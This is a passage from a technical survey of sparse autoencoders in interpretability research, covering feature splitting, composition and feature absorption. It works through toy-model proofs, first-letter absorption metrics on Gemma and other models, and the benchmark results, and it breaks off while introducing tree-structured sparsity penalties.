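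This undercuts the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, because splitting would end in a list of inputs rather than a set of true features. Splitting does not always go that far, however. Inputs that lie along the same ray can share a latent, and further latents bring no gain once every reconstruction error is below a level set by λ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that, in small networks trained on a few artificial tasks, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was adequate. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising at every size tested. Language has vastly more distinct things to represent than those tasks did, and no dictionary discussed here comes near the point where splitting would have to end.

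### Composition

Splitting divides one concept into its kinds, whereas composition merges independent concepts, as in the "red triangle" latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composition with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one per colour and one per shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A sparsity penalty favours nine latents, one per combination, because only one needs to be active at a time.

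The same pressure produces both splitting and composition, so they are hard to tell apart in a real dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical text and, in a larger dictionary, one for "the" in writing on machine learning. Either could be a piece of a split "the" latent or a composition of a word and a topic. They also noted that latents at one dictionary size may both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so the refinement is "more complex than a tree". To distinguish splitting from composition, one has to know whether the concepts involved are independent, which one cannot determine from the latents alone.

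### What a larger dictionary adds

Some latents in a larger dictionary are new rather than fragments of old ones. Leask and colleagues separated new latents from refinements by "stitching", or inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, but if it gets worse, that information was already there and is now included twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they instead classed a latent as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

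Doubling a dictionary for GPT-2 small from 768 to 1,536 latents produced one that fired on "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary had no close match. The published count of such new latents is 657 of 1,536, or 43 percent, which is higher than the usual summary of about a third. Bussmann and Leask put the share at 35 percent in their post, and Bussmann and colleagues later repeated "one-third". When added to the smaller dictionary one at a time, 628 of the 657 new latents improved it, while 598 of the other 879 made it worse. Retraining at the same size also produces some mismatches, but only 6 percent of latents then fall below the cut-off for a close match, so most of the 43 percent comes from the added capacity.

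The distinction between new and refined latents is less firm than it appears from these numbers. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper uses 0.4 for Gemma. In the notation of *HiPACE*, a child has a cosine of 1/√(1 + α²) with its parent, which is 0.89 for α² = 0.25 but falls below 0.7 once α exceeds about 1.02. A "Monday" latent that differs enough from "weekday" would therefore count as new, even though it came from a split. Adding it would also improve the reconstruction, because it captures information that "weekday" doesn't.

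*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) allows a latent in one dictionary to match several in another. The method gives each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, then distributes the weights of one dictionary over the latents of the other in the way that keeps the total mismatch as small as possible. Suppose "starts with L" splits into a lowercase latent with 80 percent of its weight and a capital one with 20 percent. In the idealised version of the method, the broad latent's weight divides between them in those shares. A pairwise comparison of when the latents fire would give similarities of √0.8 and √0.2, or 0.89 and 0.45, so a cut-off of 0.7 would miss the capital L latent. In a full dictionary, weight assigned to one latent is unavailable to the others, so real results are less clean.

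Narrow latents can also be broken down with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on a dictionary of 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents for each latent. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of small dictionaries trained on the model itself, so the narrow latents still contain the broad directions. But the decomposition explains only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the meta-latents look odd, such as the one for Californian cities in a latent for the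 Android operating system.

### Whether splitting does harm

Chanin and colleagues say that splitting is "not necessarily problematic". The capital and lowercase L latents are both easy to find, and anyone who wants the broad concept can check whether either one fires. For some questions, the two separate latents may even be more useful. Accuracy also did not fall steadily with dictionary size when Leask and colleagues used the single best latent to classify text in eight datasets. The effect of size varied by dataset.

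Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned about splitting. If a "punctuation mark" latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each may be interpretable, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for the broad concept. Its direction remains only as a component of the narrow latents' decoder directions. If the model uses the broad concept, a person reading the list of latents will not see that.

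Meta-SAEs can partly recover a broad feature after it has split. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, describe a latent for the word "talk" that split into seven when the dictionary doubled in size, including "talk" as a noun and "talk" at the start of a sentence. The narrow latents they list all share a meta-latent for talking and speaking, which would let one regroup them without labels. However, they trained this meta-SAE on dictionaries of eight sizes, and suspect the broad meta-latent appeared because the smaller dictionaries still had broad latents.

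The harm from splitting depends mainly on how many pieces there are and whether anyone can list them all. Splitting the letter L into its two forms is no obstacle because everyone knows there are only two, but nobody has a complete list of the kinds of deception. If deception splits into 20 latents that each cover an equal share of cases, and a reviewer recognises 15 of them, a detector combining those 15 has a recall of at most 0.75, however accurate each label is. Labelled examples would help find the other five only if the person collecting them had already thought of those kinds of deception.

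## How a broad feature comes to have exceptions

A latent for a broad concept can fail to fire on some examples of that concept. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found one that looks like a detector for tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short". Instead, a latent that responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT", fires. The researchers named this effect feature absorption.

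Let B be a kind of A. Under absorption, the latent that seems to stand for A represents "A except B", and the latent for B carries the direction of A as well as its own. The reconstruction loses nothing, because B's latent supplies both. But if A is "starts with S" and B is the word "short", a person who reads the list of latents active on "short" will find no entry for words that start with S.

### Absorption and splitting

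When a "starts with L" latent splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase, anyone who has seen one can guess that the other exists. The effects of absorption are much harder to guess. Few people would look for spelling information in a latent for the word "short", and the label "starts with S" doesn't show which words the latent misses. These exceptions depend on which narrower concepts have their own latents, which in turn depends on the dictionary's size and training text.

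Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with a catch-all category. His conditions rule out a "dog" latent alongside a "Labrador" latent, but allow one latent per breed. They also allow one latent for Labradors and another for all other dogs, since these two never fire together. Absorption can begin with a latent for a single breed, whereas a full split needs one for every breed, so absorption should appear wherever a dictionary has room for some of a concept's children but not all.

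Someone who reads only a latent's strongest examples would mistake the catch-all latent for a "dog" latent. They would also think that a latent for "deception other than concealment" covers all deception.

### A toy experiment with known concepts

Nobody knows the true concept directions in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four concepts, numbered 0 to 3. Each concept has a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the other three. An activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each with a strength of exactly 1. Concept 0 is present in 25 percent of activations and the others in 5 percent each. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. The task should be easy, because the directions don't overlap and the SAE has a latent for every concept.

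In the first run, the concepts occurred independently, and the SAE recovered all four. Each latent's encoder row and decoder column matched a single concept.

In the second run, the researchers let concept 1 appear only together with concept 0, though still in 5 percent of activations overall. They changed nothing else. The SAE learned the following latents.

| Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
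|---|---|---|
| 0 | concept 0 without concept 1 | direction of concept 0 |
| 1 | concept 1 | directions of concepts 0 and 1 |
| 2 and 3 | one of the independent concepts each | direction of that concept |

Latent 0 does not fire when concepts 0 and 1 are both present, because its encoder row has become the direction of concept 0 minus the direction of concept 1, which makes the dot product 1 − 1 = 0. As a detector for concept 0, the latent has no false positives, but its recall is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

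The decoder column of latent 0 still matches concept 0 perfectly, so inspecting decoder directions would not reveal the gap. Absorption appears instead as a mismatch between the encoder row and the decoder column. Chanin and colleagues suggest that one might use this mismatch to detect absorption in real dictionaries, but caution that it can have other causes.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

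The same paper proves that absorption reduces the sparsity cost without harming the reconstruction. Let d_A and d_B be the directions of the parent and the child. They are at right angles and have length one. Both concepts are present in a share p11 of inputs and the parent alone in a share p10, and the child never appears alone. The proof considers a family of SAEs without biases, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

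encoder rows: d_A − δd_B for latent A, d_B for latent B

decoder columns: d_A for latent A, d_B + δd_A for latent B

At δ = 0 each latent represents its own concept, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. If only the parent is present, then f_A = 1 and f_B = 0, and the reconstruction is d_A, as it should be. If both are present, then

f_A = (d_A − δd_B) · (d_A + d_B) = 1 − δ

f_B = d_B · (d_A + d_B) = 1

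x̂ = (1 − δ)d_A + (d_B + δd_A) = d_A + d_B

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect at every degree of absorption. The total activity is 1 when the parent is alone and 2 − δ when both are present, which gives an average L1 cost of

p11(2 − δ) + p10

With the toy experiment's rates, p11 = 0.05 and p10 = 0.20, the sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption (δ = 1). Reconstruction error is zero throughout this family of solutions, so it does not offset the reduction. A smaller λ weakens the pressure toward absorption, but full absorption still gives the lowest loss in the family for any positive λ.

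The proof leaves the length of the decoder columns free, however. The column d_B + δd_A has length √(1 + δ²), so it grows with absorption, and a longer column lets a latent do the same work with less activity. Part of the saving could therefore be an artefact of scale, of the kind that designers prevent by fixing every column at length one. To check, divide the column by its length and multiply f_B by the same factor. The reconstruction doesn't change, and the cost becomes

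p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10

| δ | Cost with free column length | Cost with columns of length one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

A little under three fifths of the reduction in loss remains. The loss still falls at every step because two latents reach the point d_A + d_B along two sides of a square, with a total activity of 2, while one latent reaches it along the diagonal, with an activity of √2. This reduction depends on a penalty that applies to each latent separately, and a tree-structured penalty can make the loss rise instead.

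In an SAE without an L1 term, a limit on active latents can have a similar effect. Chanin and colleagues tested this with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the limit for a whole batch, so one input can have more than k active latents if others have fewer. They used twelve orthogonal concepts. The parent was present in 40 percent of inputs and the child in 60 percent of those, while the other ten concepts were each present in 15 percent. An input therefore contained 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 concepts on average, slightly more than the limit of k = 2. Full absorption removes one active latent on 24 percent of inputs, which lowers the average to 1.90, within the limit. The SAE learned a clear absorption pattern. The faithful dictionary would have fit within a limit of k = 3, so this experiment doesn't show whether absorption also occurs under a looser limit.

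### When the parent latent only weakens

In the main toy experiment every concept has a strength of exactly 1, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent concept's strength vary a little around 1, the parent latent still fired alongside the child latent, but only weakly. They call this partial absorption, and it is also known as soft absorption.

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent latent | Child latent |
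|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers are consistent if the child latent's column has length one. An activity of 1.27 then supplies 1 unit of the child's direction and √(1.27² − 1²) ≈ 0.78 units of the parent's. The child latent adds this same amount whatever the parent's actual strength. The parent latent supplies the rest, 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 in the second row and 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the child latent already supplies slightly too much of the parent's direction, but a latent can't take a negative value to remove the excess, so the parent latent stays at zero.

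A threshold of zero would still detect the parent's weak activity in the second and third rows. A threshold of 0.5, which might seem sensible for a latent that normally fires at 1, would miss the parent in all three cases where the child is present.

Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE on data in which 5 percent of the child's appearances came without the parent. When both concepts were present, the parent latent now fired at 0.67, and the child latent contained less of the parent's direction, about 0.32 units instead of 0.78. When the child appeared alone, the SAE still added roughly 0.29 units of the absent parent's direction to the reconstruction.

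This error is what limits absorption when the hierarchy is imperfect, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose the child latent's column contains a small amount a of the parent's direction. Whenever both concepts are present, the parent latent's activity can fall by a, which saves λa. Whenever the child is alone, the unwanted part adds about a² to the squared error. If the decoder also has a bias, which can carry a little of the parent's direction on every input, the loss is lowest near

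a ≈ (λ/2) × (odds of A when B is present − odds of A when B is absent)

where the odds are the probability that A is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For independent concepts the two odds are equal and a is zero, in line with the first toy run. If 95 percent of the child's appearances include the parent, the first odds are 19, and with the toy experiment's base rates a comes to about 9.4λ. If the child never appears without the parent, the first odds are infinite, and a rises to its limit of 1 however small λ is.

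Ordinary correlation has a much weaker effect. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a pair in which B was present in 20 percent of the inputs with A and 10 percent of those without A. The formula gives about 0.2λ for this pair, around a fiftieth of the value for the 95 percent case. An SAE with one latent per concept recovered both.

The outcome also depends on the number of latents. The same researchers trained an SAE with a single latent on a strictly nested pair, so no child latent could absorb anything. The latent learned the parent's direction plus about a quarter as much of the child's, in both its encoder and decoder. The researchers call this feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error, which falls when the latent includes some of the child. Dorrell derives the same mixing from his optimality conditions. A dictionary with a "dog" latent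 but none for "Labrador" has to put some of the Labrador direction into "dog", even if the two directions are at right angles.

### Beyond right angles and two latents

Chanin and colleagues prove that, within one family of SAEs, the one with the most absorption has the lowest loss. The proof assumes that features have orthogonal directions and equal strengths, and it doesn't rule out a lower loss for an SAE outside the family.

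Orthogonality is the less worrying of these assumptions. The vectors for "animal" and "dog" overlap heavily, but the proof only needs d_B to be what a dog adds to the parent's direction. In the concept geometry of Park and colleagues, that difference is nearly at right angles to the parent, and the average cosines that Shang and colleagues report imply that it is almost as long. (Both results concern whitened spaces, so they may not carry over exactly to the activations an SAE receives.)

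The saving also occurs at other angles. If d_A and d_B have a cosine of c, the single latent that replaces them on joint inputs has an activity of √(2 + 2c), compared with 2 for two separate latents. This saves 0.59 per joint input at c = 0 and 0.27 at c = 0.5. The saving disappears only at c = 1, when the two directions are the same. Dorrell reaches this conclusion without choosing a family of solutions in advance, since his conditions rule out the faithful parent-child pair at any other angle. But his conditions are necessary, not sufficient, so they don't determine what replaces the pair. They also assume that every input gets its best possible code, which a real encoder may be unable to compute.

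Absorption can also be explained without the L1 penalty. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study a loss that contains only the reconstruction error, with sparsity coming from the activation function. They prove that if an encoder can have one latent for dogs, one for cats and one for horses, it can also have a latent for border collies alone, with the "dog" latent covering only the other breeds. They link such patterns to partial minima, which are settings where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss. Training can get stuck at these points even if a better dictionary exists.

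This is weaker support than the cost argument because it shows only that training could stop at an absorbed dictionary, not that it tends to. The analysis also approximates the loss by considering inputs with one concept at a time, which fits a hierarchy poorly because the child concept always appears with its parent.

### What training finds

A proof about the best possible dictionary might be of little use in predicting the dictionaries that training produces. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in MAIS, a research agenda on superposition. According to Plascencia, MAIS also proves a stronger result than the one for the δ family: for two nested concepts and ideal codes, the dictionary with the lowest loss of all has one latent for the parent and one for the normalised sum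 of both directions, which is full absorption.

The experiment was much harder than the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. It had 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, so their directions overlapped considerably, and about eight concepts were present at once when none were nested. Plascencia grouped the concepts into 128 pairs and varied the fraction of nested pairs from zero to one. The SAEs were plain, with an L1 penalty and unit-length columns. A concept counted as recovered if it had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. A latent counted as a merge if it was very close to a weighted sum of two concepts but not too close to either one.

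None of the 200 SAEs trained exactly as the agenda prescribes recovered all 256 concepts or contained a merge. Only 215 of their 51,200 possible matches between a concept and a latent reached the cosine threshold. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small batches across the full range of settings, also failed to recover all the concepts and contained no merges. Every SAE ended in what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase, where the reconstruction is almost perfect but few latents correspond to a concept. The median best cosine between a concept and any latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the settings, while 256 random directions in this space would give about 0.34.

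The codes were also far from sparse. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, about 115 were active on an average input that contained only six concepts. This count includes any value above 10⁻⁸, so some of the activity may be negligible. Doubling the training time at that setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

Nesting made little difference to any of this, but the experiment was a weak test of its effect. A nested child was present in only one input in 1,024, whereas the child in the toy experiment appeared in one in 20. The saving from absorption is proportional to how often parent and child occur together, so the pressure toward absorption was roughly 50 times weaker for each pair, before allowing for differences in strength. Plascencia also notes that the design makes nested children rarer as well as dependent, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from that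 of dependence.

The definition of a merge is also stricter than that of absorption. It requires a cosine of at most 0.9 with each concept, which excludes a child latent that has taken in less than about half a unit of the parent's direction. In the toy experiment with 95 percent co-occurrence, the child latent has a cosine of about 0.95 with its own concept, so it would be right at the threshold for recovery. The test uses only decoder columns and would not detect the weakened parent latent.

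The diffuse phase may result more from the type of SAE than from the concepts. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions and no nesting. A plain SAE with 16,000 latents recovered none of the concepts at a threshold of 0.95, and its average best cosine was 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 that random directions would give. A TopK SAE of the same size recovered 84.9 percent. Plascencia lists the plain architecture as a possible explanation, along with the large number of concepts present at once and the strict thresholds, and leaves testing other designs to future work.

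Given these results, the fact that absorption lowers the loss is weaker evidence that training produces it, and a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right concepts. The results do not show that dictionaries for language models are diffuse. JumpReLU, a design with a learned threshold for each latent, recovered nothing on Tang and colleagues' benchmark. Gemma Scope uses the same design, yet in the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues examined, one latent, or at most a few, clearly stood out as the match for each first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

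## How absorption is measured in language models

Measuring absorption requires knowing where a latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues therefore tested for absorption in real language models using first letters, which, unlike most concepts, have a complete and undisputed list of cases because anyone can read them off the token. First letters also provide a hierarchy, because any word with its own latent, such as "short", is a child of its first letter.

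### The first-letter test

A language model receives "dog" as a single unit, called a token, without its letters, so it has to learn from its training text that the word starts with D. Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for this knowledge with prompts that give a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and then a new word. Gemma does this well for words of every length, though it gets worse at spelling longer words in full. The researchers used tokens that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. They recorded the activation at the word itself, trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the tokens, and kept the rest for testing.

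They then tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder row best matched the probe and measured how well it identified the letter. These latents did not match the probes' average F1 score in any dictionary. A poor choice of latents does not seem to explain the gap, because choosing them with a one-latent sparse probe gave nearly identical results. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

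The latents influence the model's answers. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for another, random letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model name the new letter. But the effect on individual words varied widely around the average, with the model's answer changing completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the unchanged answers, if latents specific to those words still carried the original letter.

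### Latents 6510 and 1085

Latent 6510, in a dictionary for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, is the "starts with S" latent. In a list of words that start with S, it fires on every word except "short", where latent 1085 fires instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But a latent's contribution along the probe direction is its cosine similarity multiplied by its activation, and 1085 fires about five times as strongly as 6510. That comparison must be with 6510's activation on other words, since 6510 doesn't fire on "short". Each latent therefore adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction when it fires.

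To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time, setting each latent's activation to zero and observing how the output changed. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the ablation was the only change to the model's normal computation. They scored the output by taking the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for that letter) and subtracting the average logit of the other 25 letters.

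Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered this score by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by far less than 0.5. A drop of 6 makes the odds of S against a typical wrong letter about 400 times lower.

This alone does not prove absorption, because later layers might identify the word "short" and then retrieve its spelling. When the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the effect disappeared. The probe direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the latent's decoder column, so it accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the column's squared length, but it was responsible for essentially all of the latent's influence on the answer.

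### The absorption rate

To count such cases across whole dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. The procedure for each letter is as follows.

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing. There may be several if the letter has split, as L does into capital and lowercase.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
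3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to the full experiment.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the most damaging ablation has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

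Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latent misses 150 of them, and 60 of those misses pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is then 6 percent, although the latent misses 15 percent of the tokens. Measuring how much a latent misses requires its recall, because the absorption rate counts only the misses that can be clearly attributed to another latent.

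In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also trained L1 and TopK SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and all of these SAEs showed absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports the same trends with width and sparsity in a separate set of ReLU and TopK dictionaries.

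Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they say that a range of values would work about as well. They would accept anything from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect. The cosine threshold is mainly a quick filter. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a random direction in that space exceeds a cosine of 0.025 with the probe roughly one time in nine. Most of the absorbing latents they found had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, which are harder to attribute to chance.

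The procedure therefore relies almost entirely on the ablation, but it doesn't repeat the ablation with the probe direction removed, which is the check that made the "short" case convincing. It could count a word latent as absorption when that latent matters only because later layers look up the word's spelling.

Two other requirements of the metric make the measured rate too low. It requires one dominant absorbing latent, so it misses cases where two or three latents absorb the feature together. It also requires the main latents to be completely off, which excludes soft absorption. Chanin and colleagues think the rate is probably an underestimate overall and describe it as a conservative baseline.

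The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it will give its answer. Ablating a latent at the word then has almost no effect, whether or not absorption has occurred.

### Later versions of the metric

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaced ablation with a measure that works at every layer. Let p be the probe direction, of length one. A latent with activation f and decoder direction d contributes f(d · p) along it. If the main latents together contribute M, and other latents that point the same way contribute A, then

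absorption score = A / (A + M)

An input scores above zero only if M is less than the activation's projection onto p. The final score is the average over all test tokens the probe classifies correctly.

This version includes soft absorption and allows several absorbing latents. In the toy experiment where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent supplied 0.22 units of the parent direction and the child latent supplied 0.78. The new score for that input is 0.78, whereas the original metric would give it zero because the parent latent still fired. Manual inspection had shown that such cases are common, and in some SAEs most absorption was weak, shared between latents, or both. However, the new score no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction.

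Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption fell as L0 rose and increased with dictionary size for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. These patterns differed substantially on the much smaller model Pythia-160M, which they attribute to its weaker grasp of concepts such as spelling. In a comparison by Bussmann and colleagues at an L0 of 40, BatchTopK SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs.

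Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the settings vary. The settings listed in *SAEBench* have no minimum cosine and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so latents that overlap with the probe by chance also count. Other work that uses the benchmark allows at most three absorbing latents and requires a cosine of at least 0.1, which would exclude many of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found.

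The metric's noise level is also unclear. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of the suite's other evaluations and concluded that two should not be used, partly because SAEs scored worse on them with more training. He left out absorption on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality.

Artificial data avoids the need for a probe. In *SynthSAEBench*, 10,880 of the 16,384 known concepts form 128 trees, in which each parent has four mutually exclusive children and a child can appear only with its parent. Since the benchmark records which concepts are present in each input, one can calculate the precision and recall of every latent directly. As in Gemma, precision trades off against recall depending on L0, and no type of SAE achieves a perfect score. But the recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so hedging,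 as well as absorption, probably contributes to their errors.

### From spelling to meaning

First letters are convenient to test but unusual as concepts. A word's first letter never changes with context, but whether a sentence is deceptive can depend on the conversation. The parent concept also has almost nothing to do with the meaning of its children. Anyone can check a first-letter probe against the spelling of the words, while the accuracy of a deception probe would depend on the judgement of whoever labelled its examples. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs cover only concepts with reliable labels, a small part of what a model represents. The first-letter task has nonetheless remained the standard, and Cao and colleagues used it in 2026 to evaluate their tree-shaped SAE.

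Still, there is reason to expect absorption in other concepts, since the toy experiments produced it with arbitrary directions that had no meaning.

Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents and compared the latents across sizes. In the 300-latent dictionary, latent 65 fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Its closest match in the 1,000-latent dictionary, latent 66, still fired on female words in general but not on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents (359 and 861). Someone who looked only at the larger dictionary could easily miss that the model treats Lily as a female name.

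This case involves meaning. Finding it required no labelled data because the smaller dictionary showed where the broad latent used to fire. But this is only one example from a very small model, and a smaller dictionary is an imperfect reference because its own latents may already have gaps.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extended the *SAEBench* method to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours, languages and animals, each with 4 to 16 members. For each family, they trained a probe on GPT-2 small to tell the family's members from other words in ordinary text, then checked whether the family's main latents fired on those members. The table gives their results for dictionaries of 24,576 latents. "Mean" is the average absorption score, and "full" is the share of cases in which every main latent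 was off and one other latent supplied at least 40 percent of the activation's projection onto the probe.

| Concepts | Measure | SAE | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | Mean | TopK | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| First letters | Mean | BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| First letters | Full | TopK | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| First letters | Full | BatchTopK | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
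| Families | Mean | TopK | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Families | Mean | BatchTopK | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Families | Full | TopK | 27.1% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| Families | Full | BatchTopK | 30.0% | 29.6% | 27.2% |

Mean absorption was at least twice as high for the families as for first letters in every setting, and full absorption was usually a little higher. The spelling test therefore does not appear to exaggerate absorption, although the numbers are noisy. For TopK at an L0 of 120, mean absorption for the families had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs. The two tests also used different inputs, since the letters came from spelling prompts and the families from ordinary text.

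The family figures probably include some splitting as well as absorption. Weekdays are mutually exclusive, so their latents should replace a broad one entirely. The usual 0.03 threshold for detecting splits is meant to allow for this. But if a family of 16 equally common members had split completely, the sixteenth latent would raise F1 by only 0.032. If the members were slightly uneven in frequency, the latents for the rarest would fall below the threshold, and the method would count them as absorbing. Someone who watches only the main latents would miss those members in either case.

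The trend with L0 is harder to explain. In Gemma, absorption fell as the code became less sparse, but here the mean rose. The cosine filters may be part of the reason. The full rate includes latents with a cosine of at least 0.025, while the mean includes only those with at least 0.1. With the same filter, the mean could never be lower than the full rate, because a fully absorbed input has a score of 1. But for first letters at an L0 of 60, TopK has a full rate of 22.0 percent and a mean of 11.6 percent, so the mean must be leaving out many real cases in the sparsest dictionaries.

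The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the full rate for first letters also rose with L0 in the BatchTopK dictionaries. The model may matter too. GPT-2 small is close in size to Pythia-160M, where Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns. Dalili and Mahdavi found more first-letter absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in BatchTopK ones, the opposite of the result for Gemma. A denser code may therefore not reduce absorption in every model.

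### Searching without labels

All of these tests start from a concept that someone has chosen, but an overseer would also want to find gaps in latents for concepts nobody thought to test. One could look for these gaps by searching a dictionary for pairs of latents that have similar effects but never fire together, a pattern that absorption should produce. For example, the latents for "starts with S" and "short" both influence the model's prediction of a word's first letter, but under full absorption they never fire on the same token.

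Researchers tried to detect absorption in Gemma-2-2B by ablating latents in one Gemma Scope dictionary, recording how each ablation changed the latents of a dictionary at a later layer, and comparing the patterns of change. The similarity scores did not split into two groups, one for absorbed pairs and one for all other pairs, as they would have if the method worked. Pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

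Some of the pairs the search proposed were unrelated. Others had not fired together in about a million existing prompts, but did once someone wrote a suitable one. For instance, a latent for words that start with E and one for elephants and their relatives might seem mutually exclusive until the word "elephant" appears. It also picked up pairs like "Barack" and "Obama", which can't fire on the same token and naturally have similar effects. Ordinary splitting produces the same pattern, since the latents for capital and lowercase L never fire together and both affect the model's answer about the first letter.

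Even in theory, the method can miss absorption. If the later dictionary has also absorbed "starts with S" into its own "short" latent, then ablating either "short" or "starts with S" in the first dictionary changes only the matching latent in the second, and the two latents appear unrelated. This is most likely with common words, because any dictionary trained on similar text would tend to give them their own latents.

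## Sparsity penalties that follow a tree

Absorption is hard to find in a finished dictionary, so it would be better to train dictionaries without it. The usual sparsity penalties encourage absorption by penalizing each latent separately. Penalties that follow a hierarchy were developed in statistics and in sparse coding, the search-based predecessor of SAEs, more than ten years before the first SAEs for language models.

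### Charging for subtrees

Take a small tree with "animal" at the root and "dog" and "cat" below it. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, look for codes that obey the rule

α_j ≠ 0 ⇒ α_k ≠ 0 for every ancestor k of j

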